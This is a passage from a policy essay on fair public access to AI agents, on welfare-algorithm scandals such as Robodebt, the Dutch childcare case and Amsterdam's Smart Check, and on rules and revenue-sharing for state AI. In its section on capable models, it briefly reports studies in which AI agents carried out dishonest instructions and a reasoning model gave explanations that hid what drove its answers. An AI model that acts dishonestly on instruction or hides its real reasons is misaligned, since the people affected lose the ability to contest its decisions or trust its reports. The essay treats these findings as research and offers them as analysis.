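The promise of unlimited use is therefore affordable as long as most people only chat. If agents become popular, the government will have to lease more chips, or the companies will have to make people wait, give them weaker models or charge them. The rules 안 describes keep the core functions free but let companies charge for advanced or specialised ones, or fund them with advertising. A poor household could then chat for free but be unable to afford the functions it needs for harder work.

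The public service is far from giving people access to the strongest model. 서 reports that the science ministry has set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 newer chips to build a frontier model, 15 times the budget for AI for All. The state could reserve some of that compute for public use, but it would have to decide this before the developers and the armed forces come to rely on all of it.

### How a free service can miss the people who need it most

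Officials intend to judge the Korean services largely by how many people use them. From March 2027, they are also likely to move chips to the consortia with the most active users, according to Han and Shin. This avoids leaving chips idle, but it rewards a consortium as much for attracting a student who already uses ChatGPT as for helping a disabled pensioner use AI for the first time, even though the pensioner costs more to reach. A government could correct for this by counting the pensioner as, for example, three users when it allocates chips.

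The programme may also be aimed at the wrong people. About 23 million South Koreans use generative AI, and Kim and Han report that the government plans to focus mainly on the 21 million or so who don't pay for it. Some 28 million other residents don't use it at all. Many are small children, but the rest are probably the people most likely to be left behind by a new technology.

Two weeks before the launch, the government hadn't settled what people would pay. President Lee Jae-myung said on 1 December that the service shouldn't be free, because people place little value on free things. 최 (2026), in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*, reports that Lee would rather have people pay and get the money back, perhaps in a local currency. People with no money can't pay first and wait for a refund. Lee also suggested vouchers that people could spend with any company they preferred. If everyone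 received a voucher of the same value, companies would have a reason to compete for poor customers.

Lee's proposed "data dividend" is riskier. It would pay people to share records of how they use AI, and pay heavier users more. The heaviest users elsewhere tend to be better educated, so the dividend could easily favour people who are already doing well. It would also tempt people who are short of money to sell records of their debts, illnesses and family problems. AsiaOne adds that the service will detect users' locations, which could endanger a woman hiding from a violent husband if the data leaked. She should be able to turn off location detection without losing access to the service.

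The president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, says the state will bear the early risk and withdraw once the market can sustain itself (최, 2026, *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장*). A company that needed revenue would then have reason to charge for the service or close an expensive phone line. If the government wants access to be a right, it should specify in law which functions must stay free, and for whom, after the subsidies end.

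### Availability, quality and number of agents

Giving everyone a free AI agent would still leave large inequalities. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to AI agents and from differences in the agents' quality and number.

Availability depends partly on whether anyone offers an agent that is legal and works where a person lives. It also depends on whether she can use it, given its price, her language and her skills. South Korea's phone service is meant to address this second problem, and the country's free chips help with the price.

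Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, behaviour and ability to use outside systems such as databases. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and the use of outside systems to matter most for inequality. An agent that gives excellent advice about a benefit may still be of limited use if the benefits office won't accept an application from it.

The number of agents matters because many of them can work on a problem at once. Several fairly weak agents can sometimes outperform a strong one, particularly if they use different models or methods. But each additional near-identical agent helps less, so a state can't fully make up for a weak public model by giving people more copies of it.

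Sharp and colleagues think that agents differ from earlier technologies in two ways. Someone with many agents is more like an employer with a large staff than a worker with a better tool. Agents may also compete directly with each other, for instance when a borrower's agent negotiates with a lender's. If a stronger agent won the lender an extra 2 percentage points of interest on a loan of 10 million won, the borrower would pay 200,000 won more a year, which is 12 times what AI for All would spend on each of 15 million users.

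A minimum standard works better for some tasks than for others. To fill in a form, an agent only has to be good enough, and it doesn't matter if a rich person has a better one. In a negotiation or a court case, an agent that is good enough today may lose once the other side upgrades. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", which treats access to agents as one of Rawls's primary goods, the all-purpose means that people need whatever their aims in life. Everyone would be entitled to a useful agent, even if other people had more or better ones. That may not be enough in disputes with landlords, employers and the state, so the law should also require the public agent to keep pace with what the stronger party uses.

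### How a single provider can lock people in

Sharp and colleagues warn that if a government guarantees access by running one service for everybody, it could weaken competition and lock people in to one supplier, which might increase inequality.

Lock-in can happen gradually. The agent builds up a record of someone's health, family and past applications. Government offices design their systems to work only with that agent, and close their counters because few people still visit them. After some years the user has forgotten how to apply without help, or never learned. If the service then gets worse or more expensive, the user can leave only by starting again with another service, which may not connect to the benefits office. A richer person could pay an accountant or a lawyer instead. Sharp and colleagues expect people with fewer alternatives to depend more on agents, and therefore to be hurt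 more by faults and interruptions.

South Korea has reduced this danger by choosing three providers, but they are not fully independent. According to Nam's list of their models, SK Telecom and KT both plan to use Motif 3, and SK Telecom and Kakao both plan to use K-EXAONE 2.0, so a fault in either model could affect two services at once. All three providers also depend on the same ministry for chips.

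Users should have a legal right to move their records to another provider in a usable form. Government systems should accept any agent that passes a security test, including one run by a charity or a trade union. People should always be able to apply without an agent, since some will refuse to use AI and others will be cut off from it by mistake.

### The Genesis Mission and the National AI Research Resource

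America's Genesis Mission is for researchers, not the general public. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, which requires the Department of Energy to build a platform combining government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. Outside organisations can take part through research agreements, and in December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 of them, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

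The order requires clear policies on who owns, licenses and sells what the mission produces, including discoveries from AI-directed experiments. It also requires the highest standards of vetting for anyone who wants to use the platform. Partnerships are meant to maximise public benefit, and the order provides for fellowships and apprenticeships, but none of its terms concerns disadvantaged groups.

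People don't always need direct access to the system to benefit from it. A patient can benefit from a drug it discovers as long as she can afford the drug, so the terms on ownership and licensing matter more to her than the rules on who can use the system. American law already has a weak protection of this kind. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own inventions they make with federal money, and lets the government license an invention to others if the owner doesn't make it reasonably available. The government never used that power in the Act's first 40 years. A state programme would do better to agree on affordable prices before the research begins, when its partners still want the compute.

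Strict vetting can also exclude people unintentionally. Unlike a large company, a small college in a poor region may have no staff to handle security forms. The programme could pay for a shared office to handle applications from such places. Publishing a model's weights would spare them the forms, but Sharp and colleagues point out that they would still have to pay for compute and engineers.

The National AI Research Resource comes closer to offering people a share of compute. The National Science Foundation, with other agencies and companies, began it as a pilot in January 2024 to give American researchers and teachers computing time, data, models and training. The federal task force that designed it recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years and made greater diversity of talent one of four goals for the resource. It can help a scientist at a poor university study problems that wealthy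 labs neglect, but it gives poor households nothing directly.

### Does wide distribution prevent concentrated power?

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in an August 2026 essay that the main risk in AI is concentrated control, and that the answer is to give everyone a capable personal agent. Haggard argues in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026) that South Korea has reached a similar conclusion by a different route.

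The case for guaranteed access has some merit. If only officials and large companies had capable agents, they could overwhelm everyone else with paperwork. Citizens with their own agents could use them to read a thousand-page plan before a hearing, find others with the same complaint and organise a response. A government would also find it harder to keep knowledge from people who could ask an agent to explain it.

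The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has replied that it matters who controls the distribution. Suppose 50 million people use personal agents run by one company on its own computers. The company can change all 50 million agents with one update, for example to favour its own products or play down a political story, and it can cut off a user at any time. Putting agents in everybody's hands this way gives people access to them but not control over them. Meta would profit from being that company, which is a reason to be careful with its argument but doesn't refute it.

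Wide distribution can also fail if one company runs more agents than everyone else combined. If those 50 million people have one agent each and a company runs 100 million for itself, the company has two-thirds of all the agents. People's agents also need the systems of banks, cloud companies and other firms, which can refuse to deal with them.

The Lowy Institute has the stronger argument, because Zuckerberg's remedy works only when people can leave their provider, keep a working copy of the model, or at least find out when somebody has changed it. The same is true when a state distributes the agents. A tenant who asks an agent for help against a government housing office also needs to know that the office can't read the conversation, and the law should forbid the office from doing so. Lee's defense of public AI, that Koreans' data should be "managed by us", doesn't give the tenant that assurance.

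### Evidence on whether equal access narrows gaps

Several experiments have found that AI helps weaker workers most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and workers solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained most. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

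In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 453 professionals with college degrees and let half of them use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users took 40 per cent less time than the others and produced work that graders rated 18 per cent higher. The gap between strong and weak writers also shrank.

An experiment in Kenya had the opposite result. In *The uneven impact of generative artificial intelligence on entrepreneurial performance*, Otis and colleagues (2026) gave some of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser through WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide. The adviser made no difference on average. But owners who were already doing well improved their results by at least 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling did at least 8 per cent worse. If one owner had earned 200 and another 100,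 these changes would widen the gap between them from 100 to 138.

The difference is probably due largely to the task. A support worker deals with a narrow range of problems, and the assistant had learned from her best colleagues' answers. A shopkeeper who asks how to save her business gets both good and bad suggestions, and has to choose between them with little money to spare for mistakes. Many poor people would ask a public chatbot questions more like the shopkeeper's, about debt, illness or a dispute with an employer. The first two experiments also involved people who already had jobs or degrees, so they are weak evidence about the groups that are hardest to reach.

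Sharp and colleagues doubt that weaker workers will still benefit once agents carry out whole jobs with little human help. An agent might spare the shopkeeper some difficult choices, but an employer might also use one to replace the support worker.

The system's design also affects how much people learn. In a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, Bastani and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot improved marks in practice sessions by 48 per cent. When the students later took an exam without it, they did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. A public service should therefore offer a teaching mode but not require it, so that someone who just needs a benefits form filled in can have the agent do it.

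Human support would help people use the advice well. If South Korea spent a tenth of the programme's 2027 budget on advisers in libraries and welfare offices, at 50 million won each, it could employ 500. If each helped 1,000 people a year, they would reach half a million. Lee has proposed giving points to people who study with the service, but people who can't use it at all first need someone to show them how. Haggard writes that a government can provide access by deciding to, but that people's gains depend on how AI affects their work and the decisions made about them.

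### When to withhold the strongest model

The strongest model may also be the most dangerous. A model that can find weaknesses in a hospital's computers can help the hospital repair them or help a criminal break in. Poor people have as much reason as anyone to fear such attacks, since they depend on public hospitals and can't easily go elsewhere. A right to the strongest model therefore can't include a right to its weights, because nobody can take them back once they have been released.

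A state can still let people use a model that it doesn't give away. It can run the model on its own computers, block requests for help with weapons or hacking, and watch for misuse. Determined people get round such filters, so for some abilities it makes sense to limit access to vetted users while defenders repair the weaknesses that the model finds. But the vetted users will tend to be banks and large software companies. A rural hospital or a small town's water supplier may need the model more and have nobody to apply for it, so the programme should enrol such places without waiting for them to apply.

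A developer might also call a model too dangerous for the public when it mainly wants to keep a commercial lead, or an agency might do so to keep the best adviser for its own side in court. Each restriction should therefore name the dangerous ability, cover only that ability where possible, and expire unless an independent board renews it. For example, if a model can design viruses, its developer could block biology questions and still let tenants use the same model as a housing lawyer.

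### Measures that would show failure

The total number of users is easy to count, but it is among the least informative measures of access. AI for All could reach 15 million monthly users, or 29 per cent of the population, without gaining any new users over 70. Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking the use of agents by income and region, and comparing free and premium agents on the same tasks. A state should also track use by age and disability, and measure what people get done with the agents. The government should set thresholds for these measures before the service opens, as it should with the triggers for a review.

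| Measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Regular use by income, age, disability and region | The poorest fifth use the service less than half as much as the richest fifth |
| Applications completed by phone, text and app | Callers finish far fewer of the applications they start |
| Share of eligible people who receive a benefit | No rise a year after the agent starts to offer it |
| Results of free and paid agents on the same tasks | The gap grows from one year to the next |
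| Time needed to change provider | People lose their records or go weeks without a service |
| Time between the strongest model's first use and public access to it | The delay grows, and nobody can name the danger that justifies it |

The share of eligible people who receive a benefit is probably the most useful of these, because it measures whether people get the money. It needs a comparison group, since a publicity campaign or a recession could also raise it. The government could choose some districts by lottery to get the agent a few months early, then compare them with the rest.

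People the service has missed have no accounts, so they don't appear in the companies' records. An independent body should find them through a representative survey, by phone and in person, and ask why they don't use the service. Someone who tried it and disliked it may need nothing more from the state, but someone it couldn't understand needs a better service.

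## Prevent harm when the state uses AI to decide about people

When someone's AI agent files a claim with a benefits office, the office may use its own AI system to judge it, and a mistake by that system can stop the person's payments. A state that has built a powerful AI system will be tempted to use it in welfare, policing and immigration, where poor people deal with officials most often. Governments have already used much simpler software in this way, sometimes with terrible results.

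### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state reimburses up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for poor families and a third for rich ones. In 2013 the tax authority, which ran the scheme, began using a model that learned from past cases and scored how likely each application was to contain errors. Not having Dutch citizenship raised an applicant's score, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). When the model selected a family, the authority suspended its payments and an official examined the file. The official couldn't see what had raised the score, and parents who asked which document was wrong or missing often got no answer.

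The authority's rules made this much worse. Officials could reclaim everything a family had received because of one missing signature. If they had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, they assumed without checking that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let her pay in instalments. Poor parents owed the most because they had received the most. On a childcare bill of €15,000, a family on the highest benefit rate would have to repay €14,400, and a family on the lowest rate €5,000. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue people whether or not they were guilty.

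Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt, but the public didn't learn of the scandal until 2018. A parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion on redress, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of ministers' answers to the lower house of parliament.

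### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt software did similar damage with simple division. Australian benefits depend on what someone earns each fortnight, but the government used tax records that showed earnings over a whole year. The software spread those earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then claimed A$500 a fortnight for six months in which she earned nothing. The software would assume that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. If that income made her ineligible for the benefit, she would appear to owe 13 payments, or A$6,500, although she had reported everything correctly. She would then have to prove that she didn't owe the money, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier.

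Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business). It used debt collectors and took money from tax refunds, according to a court notice from Services Australia (2025). The New Daily (2026) reports that some people went without food or took their own lives.

The scheme lasted that long even though many people knew something was wrong. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes the official inquiry's finding that the conflict with social security law was known from the start. Members of the appeals tribunal ruled against some of the debts, but the tribunal didn't publish those rulings and the government carried on. Self-Employed Australia reprints the inquiry's finding that the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the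 tribunal all failed to hinder the scheme. The government didn't concede until November 2019, in a court case that a legal-aid office had brought for one woman. In 2020 it reduced to zero all the debts based on averaging.

### Why most of the people a fraud test flags are honest

Better software would have spared that student, but even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms when fraud is rare. In the earlier example of a million claimants, there are 99 honest claimants for every fraudster. The test catches 90 per cent of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest claimants, so about 85 per cent of the 58,500 people it flags are honest. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 per cent for half of the people flagged to be fraudsters.

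Now suppose a fifth of the claimants belong to a minority. Its members commit fraud no more often than anyone else, but the test's false-alarm rate for them is 10 per cent.

| Group | Claimants | Fraudsters flagged | Honest people flagged | Honest share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 200,000 | 1,800 | 19,800 | 92% |
| Everyone else | 800,000 | 7,200 | 39,600 | 85% |

Doubling the minority's false-alarm rate raises the number of honest minority claimants flagged from 9,900 to 19,800. The minority then makes up a third of the honest people flagged, although it is only a fifth of all claimants.

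Real systems can be this inaccurate. Amnesty International found that 90 per cent of the cases opened because of one Danish welfare algorithm were not fraud (Fortune, 2024).

About 15 per cent of the people flagged by the test in the example are fraudsters, compared with 1 per cent of all claimants, so a flag is a reasonable basis for asking someone for another document but a very bad reason to stop their payments. If an official then checked each case independently and was exactly as accurate as the test, 8,100 fraudsters and 2,475 honest people would still be flagged, and the honest share would fall to 23 per cent. The second check helps this much only if the official reaches her own view instead of trusting the score.

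### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair system

Amsterdam knew about the earlier scandals and tried to avoid another. In 2019 it began to design Smart Check, a model to select which welfare applications investigators should examine. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not nationality, gender or age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and consulted outside experts. Different employees were to check the model's selection, investigate the application and make the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*.

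Amsterdam's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded officials to remove some variables from the algorithm but then asked them to stop the project. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway, as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts.

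In the first tests, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations, which could reflect officials' prejudices. In response, the data scientists gave more weight to cases where a Western applicant's application had deserved investigation or a non-Western applicant's had not, and less weight to the rest. This almost closed the gap.

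But in a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also recommended more investigations than the city had expected, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed them. Amsterdam cancelled the project that November, after spending roughly €535,000. Cancelling it limited the harm, although some applicants may already have gone through a needless investigation.

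Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Chance may have played a part. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 22 per cent of the women and 18 per cent of the men, a gap at least that large would occur in about one pilot in 20 even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either group. The city then returned to using caseworkers, who by its own analysis were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. A government that cancels a biased system still has to address bias among the people who replace it.

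### Why definitions of fairness conflict

Whether Smart Check was biased, and against whom, depended on the measure of bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the model before reweighting.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53% | 35% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 18% | 14% |
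| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 44% | 26% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33% | 40% |

The model appears to have been biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The measures can give different results because about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications in these data deserved investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch ones.

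A simpler example shows why this happens. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people making one claim each, with 100 incorrect claims in the first group and 200 in the second. In both groups, a test catches 80 per cent of the incorrect claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the correct ones. In the first group it flags 80 incorrect claims and 90 correct ones, so 53 per cent of its flags are wrong. In the second it flags 160 incorrect claims and 80 correct ones, so 33 per cent are wrong. Someone with a correct claim is equally likely to be flagged in either group, but a flag is much weaker evidence against someone in the first. When incorrect claims are more common in one group, no imperfect test can catch the same share of incorrect claims in both groups, wrongly flag the same share of correct ones, and produce equally reliable flags.

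The best measure depends on what happens to the people flagged. If they face an unpleasant investigation, I would prioritize the chance that an honest person is flagged, because that is what an honest claimant has most reason to care about.

 

Amsterdam chose a related measure, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Either measure favours some people over others, so elected representatives should make the choice after hearing from claimants. They should also be suspicious of recorded differences between groups, because officials will have found more of a group's mistakes if they have investigated it harder for years.

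Correcting one bias can also worsen another. Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting by nationality widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. A model can treat women and migrants each fairly on average but treat migrant women badly.

### What more capable models change

A modern language model could detect from the student's payslips that she worked for only half the year, so clerical errors like this should become rarer. But Robodebt continued for more than four years even though people could do the sum correctly, and a better model won't help people if officials ignore its results.

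More capable models can still be biased. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) swapped the gender in the case notes of 617 people receiving social care in London and had models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men, which could lead a council to give women less care. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference, so it matters which model an agency buys.

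The results of a bias test also depend on how realistic it is. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked several leading models to screen job applicants. Instructions to avoid discrimination worked in a simple test, but when the researchers added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black and female applicants. As in Amsterdam, bias appeared under realistic conditions after a simpler test had looked reassuring, and it didn't favour the groups people might expect. These models are more than a year old, so an agency should run such tests on the model it plans to use.

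Capable AI also lets the state watch many more people. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White) warns that AI lowers the cost of monitoring and puts discretion in fewer hands. If checks become so cheap that an agency runs the test with the 5 per cent false-alarm rate on every claimant each month, and the errors are independent, an honest claimant has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, she would still have a 6 per cent chance.

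If AI made decisions about people, fewer officials would be in a position to refuse an unlawful order. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which AI agents carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than human agents did. Developers can train models to refuse more often, but a state that controls the model can reverse this with further training.

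Decisions may also become harder to contest, because a model can write a convincing explanation that leaves out the real reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A claimant therefore needs the evidence behind a decision as well as the model's explanation.

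### Which uses to ban

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. It defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people are to break a rule, mainly from their resemblance to past offenders. It argues that the data inevitably reflect past injustice, and that because agencies can't measure the risk itself, they use poor substitutes, such as arrests as a measure of crime. In May 2026 a Dutch commission also urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times (2026).

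The main argument against a ban is that agencies would still have to choose whom to check. If the agency in the example checked 58,500 people at random, it would find about 585 fraudsters instead of 9,000. If it left the choice to caseworkers, their biases might be worse than the model's and harder to measure. But this argument only holds if the model is good, and Smart Check was no better than the caseworkers it was meant to help.

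A narrower ban would keep most of the benefit. The law could forbid agencies to use nationality, ethnicity or close substitutes for them to score people's risk of fraud, and forbid them to stop a payment, detain someone or refuse entry because of a score. Agencies could still act on a specific contradiction in someone's own records once an official had confirmed that the records covered the same period, a test Robodebt would have failed.

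The state could also use the same technology to find people who are missing out on benefits. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't build that instead. If the system then raised a false alarm, an honest person would get an unnecessary letter instead of losing the money for her rent.

### Protections for each decision

Before an agency uses a system, independent testers should measure its errors for each group. A small pilot may not include enough people to do this. To reliably detect a difference between false-alarm rates of 5 and 10 per cent, testers need roughly 430 honest people from each group. A pilot the size of Amsterdam's would include only about 32 people from a group that makes up 2 per cent of applicants. The testers would have to recruit more people from that group or use realistic invented cases.

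An official must then have the time, information and authority to reverse the system's recommendation. Her presence alone isn't much protection. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased by race, people followed them about 90 per cent of the time. Agencies can check for this by tracking how often officials clear people the system flags. In the million-claimant example, careful officials would clear about 85 per cent of the people flagged. Officials who cleared only 10 per cent would mostly be following the score.

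The agency should give the claimant its reasons in plain language, including the facts it relied on and where it got them. A letter stating "you earned A$1,000 in each fortnight from January to June" would let the student see the mistake at once. The agency should have to prove the debt, and her payments should continue while she disputes it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government not recover a debt during a dispute unless a law expressly allows it. It also recommended publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

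A person challenging a decision also needs a lawyer, because the agency has its own. Legal aid helped end Australia's Robodebt scheme, and it would have helped people far more if it had ended the scheme in the first year. A programme could fund legal aid with a fixed share of its spending on automated decisions. Tribunals should publish their rulings, and an agency that loses on a point of law should have to either appeal or stop applying the rule to anyone.

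An independent auditor should be able to suspend a system, and some errors should trigger suspension automatically. The law might require suspension when any group's false-alarm rate is 25 per cent higher than the average, provided the sample is large enough to rule out chance. The agency also needs staff who can pay people while the system is off. Weyl and colleagues describe how some of India's most vulnerable people were denied food rations and pensions because of failures in Aadhaar, the country's biometric identity system.

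Governments don't always learn from their own scandals. In October 2026 Australia resumed cancelling some welfare payments, although welfare groups warned that legal concerns were unresolved and safeguards were inadequate, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026).

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these protections compulsory. Since February 2025 it has banned certain uses of AI, including predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality, and some forms of social scoring. One example of banned scoring in the European Commission's guidelines is a welfare agency estimating the risk of fraud from irrelevant characteristics, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse.

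The Act classes many other systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it first uses most of these systems. It has to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could affect, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how those affected can complain. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

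The public body carries out the assessment itself and has to notify a regulator of the results, but doesn't need the regulator's approval. An agency determined to go ahead could therefore write a thorough assessment without changing anything.

These high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in welfare. The Act sets a later deadline of August 2030 for high-risk systems that public authorities already use.

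The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever builds them. A superintelligence project run by a defence ministry could therefore be exempt. If a welfare office later used the same system to judge claims, the Act would cover that use. A government might classify ordinary policing or border control as national security, so a court should be able to review the classification.

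### US federal rules

An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget classifies AI used by federal agencies as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. These include many decisions about benefits. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards for high-impact systems: testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained staff, human oversight, and a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless a senior AI official in the agency grants a waiver.

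The memorandum replaced a stricter one from 2024, in which the Biden administration required agencies to look for and reduce discrimination between groups, and to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. The current rules still require agencies to consider civil rights, but an agency could comply without publishing error rates for each group.

The rules also exclude national-security systems, so they couldn't have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance. They don't bind state governments, which run much of American welfare. Michigan, for example, relied on its own system when it falsely accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. A president can also replace the memorandum at any time, so Congress would have to pass a law to make the safeguards last.

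### Repay people without making them apply

Dutch parents had to apply for recognition as victims. Officials wrongly turned down 14,805 of them at the first check, about a third of all the victims, and recognised them only after a full assessment. Courts set the government a deadline for deciding a case 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that financial penalties for lateness no longer worked.

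The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the minister responsible, admits that one route for claiming further damages would have taken another 10 to 20 years. The government now steers parents towards standard payments for common kinds of harm and hopes to finish by the end of 2027.

Standard payments are faster but less exact. Every recognised victim gets at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly, which the minister disputes. If 20,000 parents had each wrongly received the minimum, the total would be €600 million, less than a tenth of what the government has spent on redress. That is a lot of money, but making every victim prove her losses also creates a burden, which falls mostly on the victims.

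Australia refunded or cancelled the unlawful debts, but people had to register for further compensation. About 125,000 registered and will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, those who choose a fixed payment should get it by March 2027, and individually assessed payments will start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Anyone who missed the final deadline in May 2026 gets nothing from this settlement. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the A$1.73 billion it unlawfully claimed.

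When a court or auditor finds a systematic error in a state programme, the agency should repay people automatically. It should search its own records for everyone affected, cancel any debts the error created, and refund people with interest within, say, 60 days. It should also add a fixed sum for distress and let people who lost a home or a job claim more. These payments shouldn't reduce anyone's benefits.

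This works only if the records are good enough. The Dutch government's records show that it sent parents standard letters, but not whether or how the parents replied, so the government can't use these records to determine who was wronged. An agency that uses AI should therefore record each decision from the first day, including the model version, the data it used, its recommendation, and the name of the official who approved it.

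## Share the financial returns

Redress gives people back what the state wrongly took from them, but it doesn't give them any of what the state's AI programme earns. If AI moves income from workers to owners, as in the earlier example of a falling labour share, people without assets will need a claim on the owners' gains. A government can get them that claim most cheaply at the start of the programme, while AI companies still need its money.

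The US Department of Energy missed a chance to share in Tesla's growth. It guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra in 2009 and lent Tesla $465 million in 2010. Solyndra went bankrupt, and taxpayers bore nearly all of the loss. Tesla repaid its loan early, with interest, and the government kept no shares. Tesla was later worth more than $1 trillion, so a 1 per cent stake would have been worth about 19 times the Solyndra loan.

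### Ways to raise the money

| Instrument | Who pays | When the money arrives | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits | Profitable companies | Once they report profits | The legislature |
| Tax on compute | Data-centre operators, and then their customers | From the first year | The legislature |
| Royalty on publicly funded work | Companies that sell the results | Once sales begin | Whoever the contract names |
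| Equity stake | Existing shareholders, who own less of the company | When the company pays dividends or the state sells shares | Whoever holds the shares |
| Windfall commitment | Companies with enormous profits | Perhaps never | The company, or a trust it sets up |

A public wealth fund can hold money from any of these sources. The government can spend the fund's returns on services, equal payments to everybody, or support for people whose wages fall.

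A tax on compute brings in money early, when some workers may already be losing their jobs, but misses most of the later gains. Suppose an AI company has sales of 100 and spends 70 on compute and 40 on everything else. It loses 10, so a 25 per cent tax on profits collects nothing, while a 5 per cent tax on compute collects 3.5. A few years later, it has sales of 300 and spends 100 on compute and 50 on everything else. It now makes a profit of 150, so the profits tax collects 37.5 and the compute tax only 5. Hospitals and charities that use AI would also end up paying part of the compute tax.

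Royalties suit work that the state has paid for. Israel's innovation agency usually collects 3 to 5 per cent of the sales of products it helped to fund, until the company has repaid the grant. This gives the public little of the gain if a product is hugely successful. To capture more of such gains, the US Commerce Department in 2023 required chipmakers with grants above $150 million to share part of any returns far above their forecasts, up to 75 per cent of the grant.

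Equity has no such ceiling, and a company that is still losing money can hand over shares without spending any cash. But the public may wait years for a payment.

### The Windfall Clause

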